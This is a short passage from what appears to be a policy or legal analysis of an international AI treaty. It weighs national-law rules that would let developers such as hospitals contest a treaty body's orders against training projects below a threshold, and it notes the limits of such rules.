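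National law could provide a weaker substitute by requiring a government to consider a developer's complaint and give reasons for refusing to take it further. It could also forbid the government to enforce the body's orders against projects below the floor. The second rule may help the hospitals more than a right to arbitration would, because the body would normally depend on national authorities to stop anyone from training a model. But the rule would bind only governments that chose to adopt it, and a government could repeal it without consulting the treaty's other parties.
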